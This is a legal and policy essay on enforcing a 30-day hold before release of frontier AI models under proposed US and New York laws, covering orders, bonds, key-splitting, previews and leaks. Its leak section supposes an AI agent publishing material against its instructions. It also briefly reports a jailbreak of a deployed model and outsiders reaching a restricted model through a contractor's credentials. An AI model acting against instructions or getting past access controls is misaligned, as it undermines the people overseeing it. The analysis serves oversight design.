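Suppose the Commerce Secretary serves an emergency order on day 5, and on day 8 an employee warns officials that the company will publish the weights on day 10. The Attorney General could ask for a restraining order on day 9. The developer would already face fines and prison terms for a breach, but a judge could also order specific steps, such as suspending the accounts staff would use for the upload. Anyone who disobeyed could go to jail for contempt.

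The emergency order could be narrow. The Secretary could restrict particular "means or channels of access", for example by forbidding publication of the weights while allowing hosted access.

The Illumina case offers some evidence that court orders can stop a breach. The FTC withdrew its request for an injunction against Illumina's purchase of GRAIL and relied on the European standstill instead. Illumina completed the purchase only after that.

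The hard part of stopping a breach is learning about it in time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which can be uploaded in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. So officials would need advance evidence, such as a launch schedule or a message from an employee, but a developer that meant to break the order would try not to leave any.

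The clause also has no effect until the Secretary issues an emergency order. A law with an automatic hold could use the same wording, and the government would then have to prove only that the developer planned to release the model before day 30.

Several groups that want stronger oversight support the bill. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank FAI who also supports it, reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but wants officials to have tools they can use before a catastrophe is imminent.

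### Who would have to obey the order?

An emergency order would bind only the developer, its affiliates, and people who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. Federal court rules use almost the same words for injunctions, and judges have long interpreted that wording narrowly. In 1930, Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite v. Staff* that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large".

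An independent downloader would therefore probably be free to repost the weights, even if they knew about the order. This changes if the developer asks its followers to copy the model before it has to take down the page, and the downloader agrees while knowing about the order.

A model-hosting site is a harder case. If the site keeps the developer's page online after the government sends it the order, it is arguably helping the developer break the order. If a stranger uploads the same file, the site is helping someone the order does not bind. The site might therefore have to remove the developer's page but could leave the stranger's identical page up.

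The Secretary's order takes effect "upon service", so a developer that published its weights before being served did not violate it. The order could still make the developer take down its page from then on. Under an automatic hold, the upload itself would be a breach.

The order would also cover models made by changing the original's weights, including by further training, compression or merging with another model. It would extend to models developed after the order is served if their training relied substantially on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. These clauses would stop a developer from slightly changing a forbidden model and releasing it under a new name.

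Widening the list of covered models would do less to stop other people from releasing their versions, because it would not bind more people. A competitor that independently trained its own model on the original's outputs could still release it. The developer might also have trained a smaller copy on day 3, before the order arrived. The order would not automatically cover that copy as a derived model, so the Secretary would have to name it.

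### Should an executive have to sign?

The FRONTIER Act's prison terms would apply only to wilful violations, so prosecutors would have to prove what each person knew. That is difficult in a large company where dozens of people prepare a launch.

A signed statement from a named executive would make a breach easier to prevent. On day 0, the executive could certify that the company will not release the model before day 30, that the executive controls approval of any release, and that staff have received written instructions. The executive could not later claim ignorance of the hold.

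The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 uses this method for company accounts. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The first chief executive tried under the Act, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy had signed the certification, but prosecutors still had to convince a jury that he knew about the fraud.

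California's legislature passed a similar rule for AI in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, would have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier version made a false statement perjury, but the bill's sponsor removed that provision after criticism from the industry. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

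Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead partner at an independent evaluator would have to sign an opinion on whether the developer's safety fixes were adequate. Congress could also ask the developer's chief executive for a signed promise about the release date. An honest executive would then have a strong reason to check who could upload the weights, though someone lower in the company could still make a mistake.

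### Paying a bond in advance

A bond would require the developer to deposit money, say $200 million, before a 30-day waiting period began. The developer would get the money back at the end, or lose it if it released the model early. Officials would not have to find the company's assets after a breach, which would help against foreign developers and those with little money.

A rich company that complied would pay little for the bond. At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, tying up $200 million for 30 days costs about $820,000. A start-up might need an insurer or a bank to guarantee the money. It would pay more, and might not find a guarantor, so the bond could keep small developers from releasing powerful models at all.

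US coal mining has used bonds since 1977. A company must post one before it digs, and the government can use the money to restore the land if the company does not. But some states let large companies "self-bond", which was cheaper because they only had to promise to pay, without setting money aside. Three companies with self-bonds, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, later recommended that Congress end the practice. An AI bond would also need real money behind it, because a developer could go bankrupt before paying.

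No current US bill appears to require a bond for AI releases. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, which would also ensure that money was available. But if the insurer paid rather than the developer, insurance would deter a deliberate breach less than a deposit would.

### Keeping the weights under shared control

Custody measures are meant to make an early release physically difficult. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people so that no one could unlock them alone.

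The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the idea is the same.

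The developer, the government and an independent trustee could each hold one share. On day 30 the developer and the trustee could unlock the model even if the government refused to cooperate. But the government and the trustee could also unlock it without the developer's consent.

The internet's address system relies on shared control of this kind. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects the master key that helps computers detect false address records. At least three of seven appointed volunteers must normally take part in a ceremony before anyone can use the key.

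Weights are harder to lock up than a key because people need to use them during the waiting period. Officials have to run the model to test it, and the developer may want to fix the faults they find. The developer's servers may also contain backups and versions saved during training. An inspector would have to confirm that no unlocked copy remained, since a single hidden copy would be enough for a breach.

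Government involvement in keys has also gone badly before. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the plan, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the part that gave police access. The government abandoned the plan within a few years.

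A lighter form of custody would leave the keys with the developer but require two employees to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced two-person approval and limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held its weights. If a company capped those transfers at 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model would take 100 days to transfer, more than three times as long as the hold. Such limits protect well against accidents and rogue employees, but management could still lift them unless an outside monitor would notice.

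Congress may also consider how the models behave. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on AI containment to the bill after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Duties for hosting sites

Most people find open models through a few large sites, so a law could require those sites to help enforce the waiting period. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Meta and Snap supported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use false requests to remove lawful material. The European Union gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order.

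Even an hour online may be too long for a model's weights, because one download is enough to keep the model in circulation. A hosting site would therefore have to act before the page went live. It could delay every very large new model for a day and ask officials whether a hold applied. This would affect few uploads, since few organisations can train such models, but sites and open-source developers would probably object to asking the government before publishing anything.

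A determined developer could avoid hosting sites. In December 2023, the French company Mistral AI released the weights of its Mixtral model by posting a link that let people download the files from one another's computers, so no hosting site had to approve the release.

### Losing government contracts

The US government can also bar a company from new federal contracts. It did this to the oil company BP in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP sued, and the British government supported it in court. The two sides settled in March 2014, which ended the ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised the US government for letting BP bid again.

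The threat of exclusion from government contracts would matter most to a developer that sells heavily to the government or hopes to. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, $200 million is less than 0.3 per cent of reported annual revenue. The government might also hesitate to cut off one of the few companies able to supply the most capable models. Procurement rules let officials exclude companies to protect the government, not to punish the companies, so officials would have to explain why an early release made a company an unreliable contractor.

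### Is a hold on weights censorship?

US courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, an order that blocks speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security. If weights count as speech under the First Amendment, a developer could argue that a hold on publishing them is a prior restraint.

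The best-known ruling for this view concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the code for an encryption method he had invented, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers used source code, the human-readable form, to express ideas precisely and check one another's work. They also objected that the licensing rules lacked firm time limits and court review. The dissenting judge considered the code a tool for building an encryption machine. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so the ruling does not bind other courts.

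The government usually replies that it restricts what code *does*, whatever ideas the code may express. Two other appeals courts partly accepted this. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate its function if the rules pass a less demanding test. Those rules must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) used a similar test to uphold an injunction against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

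The litigation over gun files is a closer parallel to a hold on releasing model weights, because the files are dangerous when people use them and almost impossible to recall. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. According to Forbes, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told the company to take them down because it might need an export licence.

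The company sued, and in 2016 an appeals court voted two to one to keep the restriction in place during the case. The majority reasoned that a delay would harm the company's rights only temporarily, while publication could harm national security permanently. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records, and the government settled in 2018.

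New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop publishing the files for state residents, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal. The company took the files offline but mailed them to customers on USB drives for several months. The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed gun manufacturer.

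In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. Judges must look at the type of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The company lost because its complaint did not say enough about its files for the court to apply this test. The court therefore never decided whether the law was a prior restraint.

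Both sides have claimed more than that. Everytown Law, which supports gun control, overstates a ruling that a complaint was inadequate in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames legal technicalities, although the court also set a new test. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if judges consider the code expressive enough.

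Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The request was still pending on 2 December, a week after New Jersey filed its opposition, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

Under the February test, weights look more functional than Bernstein's source code. They are long lists of numbers that a computer uses to run a model, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer could say that it published them for that purpose. A developer that offers only hosted access has a weaker claim that the hold stops it from publishing code, because users never receive the weights. It might still argue that the hold restricts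 the model's answers.

A 30-day hold with a firm end date and quick access to a judge would avoid the main faults that the Bernstein majority found. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are more vulnerable to those objections. They could last 45 days, and the bill would allow an immediate constitutional challenge only to the law itself or to the Secretary's structure and authority. A developer that accepted the law but thought an order violated its free speech rights might have to wait to challenge that order.

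Courts have occasionally blocked publication in advance. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one AI developer could likewise become pointless if a competitor released an equally capable open model.

### Developers outside the United States

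The FRONTIER Act would cover a foreign company that made its model available to Americans. But an emergency order takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer, and a company with no US office could publish its weights while officials were still trying to serve the order. Foreign courts rarely enforce another country's regulatory orders. The threat of a US prison term would do little to deter an executive in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, unless that person travels. In 2018, for example, Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver's airport at the request of the United States.

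The U.S. government has more power over the American companies that foreign developers rely on than over the developers themselves. A 2024 law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing TikTok under Chinese control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app. They restored it the next month, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law.

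A similar rule could make US hosting sites refuse a foreign model during a hold. The developer could still publish the model on a foreign site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, and Americans could download it from there.

### Would officials see a breach coming?

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the oversight work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates this post in one line of its definitions, without setting a budget or giving the office special power to hire technical experts. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules for developers and evaluators while setting up the office.

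An earlier, broader draft from the same sponsors would have given the Commerce Department's testing centre $300 million over three years, about ten times its current funding, and protected AI employees who report wrongdoing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into several bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so Congress could pass the new powers without the funding. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre but leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

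Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, since they would have access to the largest developers' records and staff. But they would look mainly for dangerous models and weak safeguards, and might not learn that someone had moved a launch to an earlier date. The bill would require them only at companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before selling anything and still be exempt.

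Employees are the most likely source of a warning. They know the launch date, and some of them must prepare the files. A worker who sees an upload scheduled for day 10 needs protection from dismissal and an official who will answer the same day. Lawyers must be ready to go to court that night. This requires only a small team on permanent call, but the bill does not provide for one.

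## Does a staged preview count as a release?

A staged preview would usually count as a release under the wording US lawmakers have used so far. Under most of the texts, letting selected customers use a model before its general launch is deployment, because it makes the model available to outsiders. The texts differ on whether testers count as outsiders, and one bill may not cover even an ordinary chatbot launch.

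Suppose the developer in the running example opens a preview on day 10 and launches on day 30. If the wording makes the preview a breach, the developer could owe $200 million, at up to $10 million a day for 20 days. Otherwise, it would owe nothing.

### Early steps in two European mergers

Mergers also happen in stages, and the EU courts have had to decide which early steps break the standstill obligation.

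In November 2013 the Danish accounting firm KPMG DK agreed to merge with its competitor EY. The agreement required KPMG DK to leave its global network, KPMG International, and it gave notice the day it signed, without waiting for the Danish competition authority to approve the merger. According to Denmark's note for the OECD's *Suspensory Effects of Merger Notifications and Gun Jumping* (2018), the authority objected because KPMG DK would have been outside the network and unable to serve the largest international companies if the merger had been blocked.

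The authority found a breach because it judged that the notice was specific to the merger, was irreversible, and could affect the market. EY appealed, and a Danish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice applied a different test in 2018. Under the ruling, reproduced in Lexxion's *2018:371 Ernst & Young v Konkurrenceradet*, a step breaches the standstill only if it wholly or partly "contributes to the change in control" of the target company. KPMG DK's notice gave EY no influence over KPMG DK, so it did not meet that test, whatever its effect on the market. Other competition rules could still apply to such a step. After the ruling, the Danish authorities conceded the case.

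Canon lost a similar argument. In March 2016 Toshiba wanted to record the proceeds from selling its medical-equipment subsidiary, TMSC, by the end of the month, which left no time for merger review. A company created for the deal, MS Holding, bought voting shares in TMSC for about €800. Canon paid about €5.28 billion, the full price of the business, mostly for options to buy the remaining voting shares later. It exercised the options in December, after the European Commission cleared the merger.

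Canon argued that it had waited for clearance before taking control. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022) rejected this argument and upheld fines totalling €28 million, about 0.5 per cent of the purchase price. The court found that the first step contributed to the change of control, because Canon had paid irreversibly and gained the sole power to decide who would eventually own TMSC. That was enough to uphold the fines, even without a finding that Canon controlled TMSC early.

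The court also treated the two purchases as a single merger. The Commission decides such cases by asking whether the companies would have agreed to each step on its own. Toshiba would almost certainly not have sold voting shares in a €5.28 billion business for €800 without the rest of the plan.

These rulings leave open how to treat the wide range of steps between giving notice to a network and paying the whole price. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds Canon's gun jumping fine for "warehousing" transaction* (2022) concludes that the Canon judgment sheds "only limited new light" on where preparation ends.

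### What a hold is meant to withhold

The courts ask whether a step shifts control because the standstill forbids taking control early. The hold on an AI model is meant to keep outsiders from using it, so the equivalent test is whether a step lets them use it.

By that test, a developer could announce a launch date, sign up customers and rent extra servers during the hold, as long as no outsider could use the new model yet. It could even retire its old model on day 5. Doing so would put pressure on officials, because blocking the new model would leave customers with neither, much as KPMG DK would have been stranded without its merger.

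Encrypted weights are harder to classify. Suppose the developer uploads them on day 10 and promises to publish the key on day 30. Until then, people can download the file but can't run the model. If the developer can still withhold the key, the upload is arguably only preparation. If it has given the key to someone else with irrevocable instructions to publish it on day 30, it has done something like what Canon did, because the release will go ahead whatever officials decide.

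The comparison is limited because access to a model comes in degrees. The General Court rejected the idea of "partial control" and said that a company either has the power to exercise decisive influence over another company or does not. But a developer might give access to ten testers, to 100 companies, or to a million subscribers with some abilities blocked. All of them are outsiders, so a law has to specify how much access is too much.

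### "Outside the custody of the developer"

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill before the US Congress, defines deployment as an action by the developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" an advanced AI system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition explicitly mentions open-source release, so it covers publishing weights.

Hosted access fits less easily, because the phrase about custody could describe two different things:

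- **The people.** The developer deploys the system if it gives access to anyone outside the company. A chatbot launch counts, and so does a preview for a single customer.
- **The system.** The developer deploys the system only if the system itself leaves the company's custody. A hosted model's weights stay where they are, so even a launch to millions of subscribers might not count.

The sponsors almost certainly meant to cover hosted launches, which are how the largest US developers sell their models, and a court would probably agree. But a developer facing a minimum fine of $1 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue for the narrower meaning.

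Defining deployment as the weights leaving the developer's custody would also produce odd results. Some developers sell access through cloud companies, which run the model on their own machines for their own customers, so the weights have arguably left the developer's custody. A launch through a cloud company would then count as deployment, but a launch of the same model on the developer's own website would not.

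The broader meaning creates a problem with testing. The bill has no exception for evaluators, so a security firm that the developer hires to attack the model through a hosted connection would be receiving access. The Energy Department would also count as an outsider. The bill requires developers to give the department weights on request, so no sensible court would treat that as an unlawful deployment, but the definition doesn't exempt it.

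These problems would matter little under S. 2938 as written, because a developer that had joined the testing programme and supplied its materials could open any preview it liked. They would matter much more if Congress used the same definition for a 30-day hold, because a developer might then breach the hold by hiring people to test the model.

### The exception for evaluation

Under the FRONTIER Act, also before the US Congress, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The bill does not use the word "custody". Someone who types questions into a hosted chatbot is using the model, so offering the chatbot to third parties counts as deployment wherever the weights are.

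The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition and the same exception. Both therefore exclude access given to a paid tester or to a government laboratory that examines the model.

The word "primary" is difficult to apply. A software company might use a new model to write code and send the developer a weekly list of the model's mistakes. The developer learns from the list, but the software company mainly wants the code. Neither text specifies whose purpose counts. The exception refers to the purpose of "making" the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts. A developer could try to qualify for the exception by writing "for evaluation only" in its contract.

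A court would probably examine what happened rather than rely on the contract. It could ask whether the recipients had to report their findings, whether they could use the model's output in their own business, and who paid whom, since a developer normally pays its testers and charges its customers. None of these facts would settle every case, because a developer can offer a free preview to attract customers.

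Internal use is not deployment under New York's law or the FRONTIER Act, because employees are not third parties. That could be a large gap at a company with 100,000 employees. Both texts address internal use separately. New York will require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use by emergency order.

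An emergency order could also set the limits of a preview case by case. The Secretary could restrict access for particular people or purposes, or only where specified safeguards were missing. For example, an order could let 20 named hospitals keep a model and bar everyone else. An automatic hold could not be tailored this way, so its general definition would have to settle more of these cases in advance.

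New York's law has a smaller problem with staged launches. A developer must publish a report that includes the model's "release date", but the law defines "deploy" and not "release date". If partners get access on 1 March, subscribers on 10 March and everyone else on 1 April, the developer could argue for any of the three dates. Since the developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, the safest choice is to publish it by 1 March.

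### An order that counts back from partners

The voluntary executive order of June 2026 counts its 30 days back from release to "trusted partners", as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) also note in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The government therefore wants the 30 days to come before the partner preview.

Under a 30-day hold on public launch that exempts partner previews, a developer planning to launch on day 30 could admit its partners on day 0, at the same time as the government. Under the order's timetable, if the full 30 days were used, officials would examine the model alone from day 0 and the partners would join on day 30. Officials would have the first chance to spot a danger, but companies that wanted to use the model to protect their systems would start a month later.

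The order does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model to everyone at once. One could argue that the public includes any trusted partners, so the government should still get access first. This gap is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a law with fines would have to close it.

### Mistral opens a preview and then the weights

Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4 in two stages in October 2026. On 6 October it opened a preview through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a hosted model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI* that the weights were due on 27 October. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, 23 days after the preview opened.

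Mistral was under no hold, but whether a timetable like its own would violate one depends on the definition of release. Suppose the developer in the running example opened the same kind of preview on day 10 and published the weights 23 days later, on day 33. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the release would occur on day 10, well within the hold. Under the narrower meaning in S. 2938, it would occur on day 33, three days after the hold expired, so the developer would not have violated it.

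The exception for evaluation would probably not have helped Mistral. Mistral thanked developers and early customers for their feedback on the preview and wrote that it had used this feedback, but developers get useful feedback from almost every hosted product. Mistral also called the preview public and described the model as its flagship, which makes it hard to argue that outsiders had access mainly to evaluate it.

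The Canon judgment suggests treating the two stages as one release, since Mistral promised the weights from the start. That argument is weaker here than in Canon's case because MS Holding's €800 purchase made no sense by itself, whereas companies routinely sell hosted access to models without ever publishing the weights.

Treating the stages separately also makes practical sense because the model changed between them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. If officials had started a 30-day examination of the preview version on 6 October, they would have spent it on a different model from the one people eventually downloaded.

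The model's refusals also protected people better before the weights came out, when Mistral could still block abusive users. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could still make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had already deployed a hosted model might therefore have to assess it again before publishing the weights. A waiting period could work the same way, with one review for the hosted version and another for the weights. That would be safer, but a developer that planned to publish its weights from the start would have to wait twice unless officials could review both together.

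Mistral Large 4 probably falls below the US bills' threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. It uses about 52 billion of its trillion parameters at each step. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so reaching the threshold would take about 320 trillion tokens. Mistral almost certainly used far fewer.

### Previews for chosen partners

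In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws in their own systems. It did not offer the model to the public.

The preview was careful, but it would probably still count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act and New York's law. The exception covers people who evaluate the model, but the partners were mainly using the model to evaluate their software. A hold that copied this definition would therefore forbid the kind of preview with the best safety argument. Anthropic could reply that the partners' work also tested the model's abilities, but it would have to show that such testing was the main purpose.

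The US government allowed two limited previews on 26 June 2026, both for recipients it had vetted. One was OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. The other restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, four days before the export restrictions ended.

Officials evidently distinguished limited from general access, but nobody outside the administration could tell where one ended and the other began. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was choosing "company by company", with "No law. No process. No oversight.", Lau and colleagues report. A written definition would answer part of that complaint because a developer could check in advance whether its preview was allowed.

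OpenAI's next big launch, GPT-6 Astra, moved through the stages faster. The company gave access to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

Here the developer released one model in two versions, a more capable one for testers and a filtered one for the public. If a hold is meant to keep dangerous cyber skills from outsiders, the testers' version matters most, even though far fewer people have it. If the hold applies to the model as a whole, the public version breaches it as well. Officials might reasonably allow the filtered version earlier, but only after checking that the filter worked, which is one of the things they need the hold for.

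### Should a hold allow previews?

The main argument for previews is that they give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the preview partners can fix 30 a day. In a 20-day preview, they would fix 600 before attackers could use the model. If everyone got access on the same day, all 1,000 flaws would still be unfixed when attackers started.

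The real advantage would be smaller, because a fix protects people only once they install it. If half of a program's users had not updated by launch day, attackers could still use the flaw against them. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Only organisations on the list get the advantage. The vetted previews in June were for American recipients, so a Canadian hospital with its own software would have had to wait.

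Previews can also reveal faults in the model. According to Lau and colleagues, the chief executive of Amazon reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary in June about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Anthropic later added a safeguard that blocked it, but the model was already public by then. Amazon would have been an obvious preview partner, so a preview might have exposed the problem earlier, although we can't know whether Amazon would have found it in time.

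A developer doesn't need many outsiders to find a model's faults. Paid testers and government evaluators can look for jailbreaks under the exception in the FRONTIER Act, without any customers using the model for their own work. The need to find faults is therefore a better reason for a testing exception than for a partner programme, and it is hardly a reason for a public beta.

If a hold exempted anything called a preview, developers might call every early launch a preview. A developer could open its model to every subscriber on day 1, charge the full price and remove the label on day 30. Software companies have long used such labels loosely. Google kept "beta" on Gmail from 2004 until 2009, by which time tens of millions of people used the service.

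A legal cap on preview access would help, but it would have to count individual users rather than organisations and forbid partners from passing on access. A preview for 50 organisations could reach 100,000 people if each organisation gives the model to 2,000 employees. If one of the partners is a cloud company that offers the model to its own customers, the number of users has no real limit. More users also mean more chances for misuse and for unauthorised people to get in.

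Previews also let a developer earn money from its largest customers during the hold. It then loses less by waiting, so it has less reason to breach, but it may also have less reason to help officials finish quickly. Its customers will start to depend on a model that officials might still block. If officials did block it on day 30, they would have to take it away from companies that had built products on it, which is harder than refusing to allow its release.

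A hold could reasonably allow a hosted preview for a fixed list of partners who defend important systems, if the developer could cut off their access within hours. This would lose some of the hold's protection, since an attacker might work for one of the partners. A preview open to anyone who signs up has much the same risks as a launch, and a hold that allowed it would achieve little.

### How each kind of access would count

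The table shows how each definition applies to seven kinds of access. The answers for S. 2938 are based on the assumption that access for people outside the company counts even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under the narrower meaning, every "probably" in that column would become "no", unless the developer handed over the weights. The last column gives the answers to the question drawn from the merger cases.

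| Kind of access | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act and New York's law | June 2026 order | Does it give outsiders what a hold withholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by employees | No | No, but separate rules apply | No | No |
| Government testing | Unclear: no exception, but the bill requires access | No, if mainly to evaluate the model | No, this is the access the order asks for | No |
| Paid red-teaming (hired testers attack the model to find faults) | Probably | No, if mainly to evaluate the model | Unclear: the order does not define "trusted partners" | Very little, if testers may only test and report |
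| Partner programme | Probably | Yes, unless mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Yes, if the partners count as trusted | Yes, for the chosen partners |
| Public beta | Probably | Almost certainly | Arguably, since the public includes any partners | Yes |
| Hosted launch | Probably | Yes | Arguably, for the same reason | Yes, until the developer withdraws access |
| Publication of weights | Yes, by name | Yes | Arguably, though the framework reportedly excludes open models | Yes, permanently |

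## Who is responsible if a model leaks during a hold?

If a thief published a model's weights during a hold, the developer would probably not have breached the hold under the wording of the main US bills. It could still be fined for weak security or for reporting the theft late. Responsibility is harder to assign if a partner passed on the weights, or if the developer secretly arranged the leak to escape the hold.

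### Five kinds of leak

The table applies to a hold that takes its definitions from the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress. The last column shows whether the bill would require the developer to report the event.

| What leaks, and how | Has the model been released? | By whom? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An announcement, without the model | No | Nobody | No |
| Hosted access, to an outsider who gets in without permission | Only to the outsider | The outsider, unless the developer knows and leaves the access open | Probably not, unless the outsider reaches the weights |
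| Weights, through a partner or employee | Yes, once unapproved people have them | The partner or employee, though the developer may have released the model earlier by giving a partner the weights | Yes |
| Weights, through a thief | To the thief, and to everyone if the thief publishes them | The thief | Yes |
| Material that an AI agent publishes against instructions | Only if it includes weights or a way to use the model | Arguably the developer, which runs the agent | Probably, as a loss of control |

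A draft blog post about Anthropic's Mythos model leaked in March 2026. Anthropic had left it among nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Readers learned that Anthropic thought the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, but the files gave them no way to use the model.

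Days later Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the company blamed a packaging error. The package did not include the model's weights. If it had, Anthropic would have released the model itself, as Microsoft did by mistake with WizardLM-2.

### Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a few people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it for selected partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) based this account on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They guessed the model's online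 location using information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

The group gained access to a hosted model, and none of these accounts reports that anyone took its weights. The members reportedly avoided carrying out cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating, and it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

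Anthropic had chosen to release the model to its partners but not to this group. If the same thing happened during a hold that allowed partner previews, the developer could fairly say that the outsiders were responsible. That defence would weaken once the developer knew about their access. A developer that discovers the outsiders on day 10 and leaves their access open until day 20 is arguably making the model available to them.

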